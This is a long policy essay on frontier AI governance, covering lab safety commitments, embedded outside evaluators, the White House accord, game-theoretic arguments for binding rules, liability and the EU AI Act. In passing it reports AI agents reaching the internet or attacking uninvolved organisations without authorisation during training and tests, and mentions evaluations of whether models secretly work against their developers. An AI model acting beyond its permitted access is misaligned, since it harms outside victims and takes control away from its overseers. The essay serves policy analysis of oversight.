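Wang and colleagues gave a zero both to a company that did nothing and to one that did everything without disclosing it, so a zero doesn't show that a company left its weights unguarded. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and companies have a good reason to keep details of their security private, since those details could help thieves. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The low score is good evidence that the public can't check this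 promise, but it is little help in judging how well any lab would resist a foreign intelligence service.

High scores have a similar weakness. A company can earn a point for something it was already doing or would have done anyway, so the study cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers suggest that, six months after making a promise, signatories publish what they did because of it.

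For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
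| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

Experts can judge quality, which a yes-or-no score doesn't measure. But the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody else can recalculate the results. The institute also campaigns on AI, and organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Its 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it took part in the survey. These two indicators cannot explain the gap between a C+ and an F, but a reader who disagrees with the institute about superintelligence has reason to discount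 the grades a little.

Neither method can show whether staff follow a published procedure. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, mainly because the company ran a broad range of tests and used many outside testers. By 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but no public document available to the graders disclosed this.

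An assessor with access to private data can test a company's claims more directly. Anthropic gave METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, an unredacted version of its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As she reads Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

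A lab and a well-informed outsider may disagree about whether the lab has reached a threshold, and under a voluntary policy the lab's opinion determines what happens next.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. The company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. The pause could be triggered only by the state of Anthropic's own safeguards.

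Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge now depends partly on other labs' progress, and no outside body decides whether a lead is significant.

Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe. If its rivals carried on with weaker protections, the least careful of them would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the newest models.

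This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but the new policy drops the promise in a close race, which is when it would matter most. A lab is then under the greatest pressure to go ahead without its safeguards, whereas one that is far ahead has time to wait for them. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change, and its reviewers described the retreat across the industry as a "moving goalpost".

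Anthropic replaced the promise before anyone could show that the company had broken it, so an audit that compared its conduct with its current policy would find no violation. Auditors would have to keep old versions of companies' policies and count each weakening as a finding, even without a violation.

In his November essay, Amodei makes a simpler promise, with no condition about competitors. He writes that if Anthropic's leaders ever stopped believing they could build AI safely, "we would stop". According to thezvi, Amodei does not explain in the essay why he expects to notice if he is wrong, or to stop if he does notice. The promise is also hard to audit because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

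### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The phrase has no agreed definition. A lab employee can usually read internal messages, talk to any colleague, and come across problems that nobody assigned to them. These freedoms matter to an evaluator because a company is unlikely to point out its own blind spots.

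On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted information.

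These terms gave reviewers more freedom than the labs had first wanted. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest, under which evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

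The other evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for this work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose a valuable partner if Faculty's report is harsh. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to be independent, including financially.

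Three weeks after the announcement, METR published a large study of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the study began well before the pledge and was separate from it, which would mean that it did not result from the new access.

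The study is still the best example of what deep access can produce. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number. Outsiders who tested only released models could not have found this, because part of the evidence came from unreleased models.

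However, the public cannot check much of it. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up too.

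The second reason is partly right, because evidence that a lab has found a way to accelerate AI research may also show others how to do it. A regulator would face the same risk in publishing that evidence, but it could read the unredacted report and act on it, as bank supervisors do with confidential accounts.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four have relevant expertise, and even critics of the agreements consider them respectable choices. They are to see some unreleased material, such as unfinished versions of models, but each has a separate and fairly narrow job.

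| Lab | Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Six staff with offices, hardware and internal systems | No approval needed, narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological risks | Lowest tier | Needs approval |
| Anthropic | Accenture (Faculty) | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
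| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with approved staff contacts | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and model versions from that run | Findings after redaction |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models for six weeks | Nothing about internal-only models |
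| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo's terms show how such limits work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must include OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They may publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The publication rules give Apollo some protection, but an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would do better to use another channel.

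In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter too, because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

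Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week there, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them much more. The published terms support the researchers' criticism, though people who have just lost their jobs may be inclined to think badly of their employer.

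Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is smaller than METR had proposed. But METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important omission. OpenAI's compliance was in question at the time, since California sued the company that week over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

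On the published terms, METR's position at Anthropic is reasonably close to an employee's, except that METR may not see model architecture. None of the arrangements at OpenAI comes close to this. They are useful short investigations by outsiders, of a kind labs already commissioned before September, but with better access than usual.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI wrote that its agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI did not present the agreements as fulfilling Altman's pledge, which would have been a much harder standard to meet.

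President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, the chipmaker. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

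1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

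The accord's first layer responds to the summer's unauthorised agent actions and covers training, when several of them happened. This is progress on paper, because the 2023 commitments applied mainly to testing and public reporting. The accord also makes someone responsible for checking compliance, which the 2023 text did not.

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no testing method. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes Trump calling it "morally binding" and praising the companies' "self-policing". The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored all four of its layers would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

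The visible action since then has concerned the third layer. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI did so when it announced its four evaluators. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Five of the six had also signed the 2023 White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues gave two of those five, Meta and Nvidia, no points for protecting model weights. The sixth, xAI, would have to change the most to comply with the accord, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

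### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures are faster than legislation. METR's staff had desks at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei promised to admit evaluators, and no legislature could have passed and enforced a law requiring this access in that time.

Voluntary commitments also allow experiments. Nobody yet knows how to run an embedded evaluation, and the labs have tried several versions, with different rules on staff contact, redaction and publication. Wang and colleagues, though critical of the White House commitments, acknowledge that voluntary schemes let companies test different methods and pursue aims other than minimising legal risk. Legislators can later copy whatever works, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

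Amodei believes that good practices spread without being required, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. thezvi likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance.

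Altman's quick imitation of the evaluator pledge is good evidence for Amodei's theory. OpenAI matched the pledge's wording the same day, but two months later it had matched much less of its substance, which is evidence of the theory's limits. The weakening of pause pledges suggests that labs may also follow one another in weakening their commitments. Anthropic had the most to gain from a reputation for caution, yet it still decided that the drawbacks of promising to stop were too great if its rivals did not make the same promise.

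In the same November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". If legislators made embedded evaluators compulsory, as he proposes, they would have to define employee-like access, and the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered so far would lead to very different definitions.

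## Theoretical arguments for and against binding rules

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals had not promised the same and might continue while it paused. The theoretical case for binding rules starts from the same problem. If a lab loses by being careful alone, a law requiring its rivals to be careful too removes most of that loss.

### Why labs may take too little care

Part of the case for binding rules does not depend on competition. It rests on externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. A lab deciding how well to isolate its tests will weigh the expense against its own likely losses, but most of the damage from an escaped agent falls on others. Tests of the newest models at the UK AI Security Institute led to 19 attacks on people and organisations uninvolved in the tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated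 like the owners of dangerous animals?*. Freedom Bunker, a partisan American site, reports that the attacks occurred in 10 of 122 test runs.

Savage Minds' *Anthropic's IPO* argues that investors in Anthropic can read about the risks of catastrophe in its prospectus and decide whether to buy, while the public bears the same risks "without ever having been asked". Because others would bear much of the harm, even a lab with no competitors has a reason to spend too little on safety.

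Competition adds a second reason, because careful work takes time. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay matters. A delay also leaves expensive machines underused. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and Savage Minds puts the share it cannot cancel at about 80%. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" and that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). A rule that delays every lab by the same six weeks leaves their order unchanged, which is what its supporters mean by a level playing field.

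A third argument is that one careless lab can endanger everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five labs independently has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6% a year. If all five labs cut their own risk to 0.2%, the total falls to 1.0%. If only four do, the total is 2.8%, most of it from the fifth lab.

### A two-lab example

The numbers in this example are also invented. Labs A and B each choose to be careful or fast. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

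| | B is careful | B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Speed gains A one point either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists say fast dominates careful, and they call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a lab gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain the other will keep its own.

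A penalty solves it if the expected cost to a fast lab is above 1. With an expected penalty of 1.5, for example, speed pays 2.5 against a careful rival and −0.5 against a fast one, so being careful is now better in both cases. The expected penalty is the fine F multiplied by the probability p that the authority detects the violation, so the condition is

p × F > 1

A fine of 2 deters violations only if the authority detects more than half of them, and a fine of 10 only if it detects more than 10%. Larger fines can make up for weak detection, up to the amount the lab can pay.

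In this example neither lab pays the fine, and each gets 3 instead of 1. A lab can therefore have an honest reason to ask for a law that restricts it, although the example is not evidence of any real lab's motives.

If the 4 is changed to 2, a lab gains less by racing ahead of a careful rival. Each lab then prefers to be careful if the other is careful (3 against 2) and fast if the other is fast (1 against 0). If q is A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful, A can expect 3q on average from being careful and q + 1 from being fast, so A will be careful if q is above one half. Credible assurances between the labs may then be enough to keep both careful without penalties.

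Assurance becomes harder with more labs. Suppose there are five, and one fast rival harms a careful lab as much as four would. A then needs to think it more likely than not that all four rivals are careful. If their choices are independent, A has to be about 84% confident that each one is careful.

A poorly enforced law could be useless if the first version is right and valuable if the second is. An expected penalty of only 0.5 changes nothing in the first version, because speed still has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the second, it lowers the confidence A needs in B from one half to one quarter.

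People who rely on voluntary standards usually assume something like the second version. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that labs should set standards together while legislation is pending, and that embedded evaluators would make this work better by letting outsiders verify what each lab does. Altman responded to the evaluator pledge with "we will do the same", which is how a lab would behave if it wanted to be careful as long as others were.

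Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, assumes the first version. Khan, in *Slippery slop*, recalls that Meta began governing itself more strictly around 2018, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. A company that promises care in public and avoids it in private is doing what the first version predicts. (Khan describes Amodei's September plan as companies policing themselves, which leaves out his request that governments make embedded evaluators compulsory.)

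Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise fits both versions, because a careful lab with a fast rival gets 0 in each. Telling them apart requires knowing what a lab does when it is confident that its rivals are being careful. Much depends on how much a lab gains by coming first. If rivals always catch up within months, the gain is small and assurance might work. If a short lead would let a lab automate its research and stay ahead permanently, the gain could be far greater than the 4 in the table. Progress towards recursive self-improvement therefore strengthens the case for penalties.

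### When information makes a race more dangerous

Assurance depends on labs having information about one another, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that some of this information makes a race more dangerous.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by reducing safety.

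Armstrong and colleagues calculated the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, for three states of knowledge:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** All teams choose s = µ/(en).
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble more than strong ones.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** Only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. If it were any safer, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

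In each case s cannot go above 1. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a few sample values:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows its own strength or its rivals'. When teams are hostile, full information, where every team knows every team's strength, is at least as dangerous as private information, where each knows only its own, because a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. In the third row, however, where enmity is low and skill matters little, full information is safer than private information.

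Labs today are probably close to the last column, since published test scores show who is near the front. A law that forced them to publish more about their capabilities could make a hostile race worse. But the model only concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, and labs can assure each other of their safety by sharing information about precautions instead. Evaluators could announce whether a lab follows the safety rules and report on its capabilities only to a regulator. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also damage the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

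In the model, a legal minimum for safety would help regardless of what the teams knew. If every team had to keep its safety level, s, at 0.9 or above, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%. However, the model simplifies a good deal by assuming a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several labs have already caused small accidents.

### Countries outside the agreement

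The two-lab example also works for two countries, each with its own AI industry. Without rules, both race and each gets 1. If country A then passes a law that makes its labs careful and country B does not, A falls to 0 and B rises to 4, and A can't fine B's labs.

Some people conclude that a treaty is needed, because the countries can get 3 each only if both are bound. Others conclude that no country should adopt a rule first, because A made itself worse off by doing so. Both conclusions follow from the same numbers, and their supporters mainly disagree about whether B would ever join. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

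If B's payoff from racing alone is 2 instead of 4, it is no longer foolish for A to go first. Once A's law makes it certain that A's labs will be careful, B gets 3 by following and 2 by racing. Opponents of going first therefore have to assume that B would gain a lot by racing alone, or that A's law would not convince B that A's labs will be careful.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger of AI escaping human control might not fall at all. The danger would instead come from Chinese models, which would catch up with American ones and eventually overtake them. This objection is persuasive for dangers that arise only from the most powerful AI, whoever builds it, but weaker for accidents at individual labs. In the five-lab illustration, four careful labs cut the total risk by about 70% even though the fifth changed nothing.

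The damage a speed limit would do depends on the size of the American lead, which Freedom Bunker, summarising Amodei, puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The 60 to 90 day wait he wants to impose on American labs would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, since staff could continue their research with older models. But a lab would have to wait again after each major model, and Chinese labs are close behind. On one index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

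The China objection is therefore serious against a limit on the speed of AI development that one country adopts alone. It is weak against a duty to report incidents, which barely slows anyone, and against a duty to protect model weights, which would help preserve the American lead. It doesn't apply to a treaty that China joins and obeys.

LawAI identifies two main approaches to China, slowing its AI development and making a deal with it, and finds a version of each in Amodei's September essay. In the example, export controls on chips reduce what B can gain by racing. If they lower B's payoff from racing while A is careful from 4 to below 3, the payoff B gets when both are careful, then B prefers to be careful whenever A is.

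In his June essay, Amodei also tried to make cooperation more valuable. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defences and the economic benefits of AI, deny chips to adversaries, and gradually admit any country willing to meet its standards. China might see this as an invitation or as an attempt to contain it. If China saw it as containment, enmity would grow, which increases the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

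### Objections that apply to any binding rule

A binding rule requires an authority that can enforce it, so anyone who distrusts that authority has a reason to object to every such rule. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei's November essay discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. A government with the power to block models could favour companies that support it, or ban the public from using a model that its own police continue to use.

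Amodei's June plan already limited the grounds for blocking a model and included protections against favouritism. He also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both.

But he does not say who could overrule the regulator. This matters more under his November plan, because the public is less likely to notice an unfair decision about training or internal use. Published reasons and quick court appeals would help, but they would slow enforcement. The objection is a strong reason to limit the regulator's powers but a weaker one to have no regulator. Without a regulator, a few executives would make the same decisions with no appeal.

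Any written law can also go out of date. Frazier (2026) argues in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that many American bills treat AI as a fixed technology and define it in ways that may not fit later models. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen the same problem in its own safety policy. He thinks a company with a rigid list of requirements could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. Legislation is much harder to change than a company's policy, which the company can rewrite fairly quickly.

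Legislators can reduce this problem by writing a general duty into the statute and leaving an agency to update the tests and thresholds. But this gives the regulator more discretion, which strengthens Le Pogam's objection. Frazier prefers sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. These force a review, but a lab that expects a rule to lapse may prepare to race as soon as it does, and its rivals will know this. Treaties are even harder to update, because every party may have to agree to a change.

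A third general objection is that binding rules are unnecessary because the law of damages already gives labs a reason to take care. If labs had to pay for all the harm they caused, governments would not need to tell them how to prevent it. Khan points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such lawsuits go ahead. But she does not think this is enough, and also wants Congress to consider compulsory testing and independent supervision.

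Existing law deals poorly with AI agents that take unauthorised actions. Rune Kvist, who runs a company that insures AI firms, told Hindustan Times that American hacking law depends on intent, so a break-in that no human intended may not be a crime. Victims' ability to sue for damages is also limited. Gabriel Weil of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, proposes strict liability, the rule that already applies to people who keep wild animals. The victim would have to show that the lab's agent caused the harm, but not that the lab was careless.

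In the two-lab example, damages work like a fine. One advantage of strict liability is that officials do not need to know which precautions are best, because the lab works that out to save money. The rule also does not go out of date when the technology changes, and it gives a regulator no power over research.

The main weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose that a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, but the lab's owners can expect to lose at most $10 billion, so their financial incentive to be careful is a tenth of what it should be. If the disaster kills most people, nobody will be left to sue. Savage Minds concludes from this that only licensing, testing in advance and a legal power to stop the activity can prevent catastrophic harm.

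Weil has suggested narrowing the gap by having courts award punitive damages after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and by requiring labs to carry insurance. But insurers would have to be willing to sell it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up a market for such policies. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that the US government should have the worst AI risks priced in advance, as it has long required insurers to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

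Dattani (2026) proposes in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the frontier companies put their own money into a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each lab would lose money when another had an accident, so it would have a reason to make sure its competitors were careful.

Amodei supports liability in addition to testing, and would let victims sue a careless company even if it had followed the rules. Weil's proposal goes further, because it would also compensate people harmed by a careful lab's escaped agent. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) suggests that the labs want regulation partly as protection from ruinous lawsuits. Amodei's stated position contradicts this, but a bill that his company supported would be better evidence.

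Liability probably works well for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the lab and the victim can be identified and the lab can afford to pay for the damage. It cannot replace preventive rules when the risk is a catastrophe. It also depends on the victim finding out who was responsible, which Hugging Face could not do by itself.

### Objections to particular designs

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. David Sacks, now co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking it by spreading fear. Le Pogam argues that rules aimed at the few labs with "armies of lawyers" let those labs write them and keep everyone else out.

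There is some evidence for this concern. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in June, which would relieve the company of obligations by overriding state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan specified this override far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend.

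Exemptions can protect smaller companies. Several duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, but Frazier notes that startups dispute whether this spares them the cost. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a small company might one day train a very dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would fit the risk better, but capability is harder to measure.

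Regulatory capture is most likely when rules are complicated, expensive to follow and written with the companies' help. A simple duty to notify the victim of a break-in within a few days costs little and gives an established lab hardly any advantage. Sacks also says that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he truly believes that frontier AI could end humanity. Even if Amodei deserved that criticism, it would not make a law any less useful.

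Rules on who may use the leading labs' systems would not stop criminals who have open-weight or stolen models. A national law could restrict domestic developers from publishing weights, but not Chinese labs, which published new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026. Banning the use of these Chinese models would be expensive. Freedom Bunker reports that they can be up to 30 times cheaper and that many American companies depend on them.

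This is a good argument against relying on access controls alone, but not against rules on how a lab contains its agents or protects its weights. An agreement that included China could in principle also cover open-weight releases.

Rules could also slow defensive work, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who have to repair them. Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best tools for defence against badly built or misused AI. Strict safeguards have already obstructed one defender, Hugging Face. If a law delayed the release of a strong model by three months, hospitals could not use it to find and repair flaws during that time, but an attacker with a stolen copy could still use it.

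Legislators can avoid most of this problem by letting defenders use a model before the public can. Anthropic did so voluntarily in November, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Amodei's proposed wait likewise exempts safety work. Such exceptions give defenders a head start, but mainly those large enough to be vetted and to make use of the model. The objection counts against a blanket delay but has little bearing on other rules.

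### The argument for a ban

Some critics think licensing would be too weak to help and might do harm. Westover and Sheffield, the AI Futures Project researchers who oppose case-by-case approval, warn of "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. Senator Bernie Sanders, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, says that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not ease off the accelerator.

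In the two-lab example, they reject the value of 3 that each lab gets when both are careful. That value is right only if careful labs can build very powerful AI fairly safely. If nobody knows how to do so, the best outcome may be a third option missing from the table, in which neither lab builds it. A licence would then only slow the race, while leading the public and investors to believe it was safe.

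Refusing licences may also become harder over time. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. Before the sale, Savage Minds argued that once pension funds owned such shares, millions of households would have an interest in opposing any slowdown.

Supporters of licensing can answer that a regulator free to refuse every application can impose a ban whenever the evidence justifies it, and will already have the inspectors to enforce it. Amodei takes roughly this view. He accepts that AI might come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material and need stricter rules, but thinks legislators should not impose them before the evidence supports them. Supporters of a ban reply that decisive evidence might come only from the disaster that a ban is meant to prevent.

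A ban would also change the temptation to cheat. If every other lab has stopped, a single lab that continues may win the entire prize. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to the lab and obeying the ban is worth 3. The expected penalty would then have to exceed 7, rather than 1, to deter cheating. But inspectors might find a forbidden training run easier to detect than a careless one, because they would only have to establish that it took place. Which effect is larger depends on how well outsiders can verify what labs do.

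A ban is a binding rule, so this is an argument against licensing, not against legislation. Licensing and a ban can also be combined, with licences below a capability threshold and a ban above it. The dispute would then be about where to set the threshold and who bears the burden of proof. Ordinary licensing might require a regulator to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, whereas a ban with exceptions would require the developer to show that it is safe, which may currently be impossible for the most capable systems.

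## What existing AI laws and earlier treaties show

In the two-lab example, a law works only if the expected penalty is larger than what a lab gains by racing. No existing AI law has come close to testing this condition. Most are less than a year old or not yet in force, and it is doubtful how far they apply to a lab's internal tests, where the incidents of 2026 began. Treaties on other subjects have a much longer record.

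### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

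These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for ignoring them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The break-in at Hugging Face came three weeks before that year ended. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

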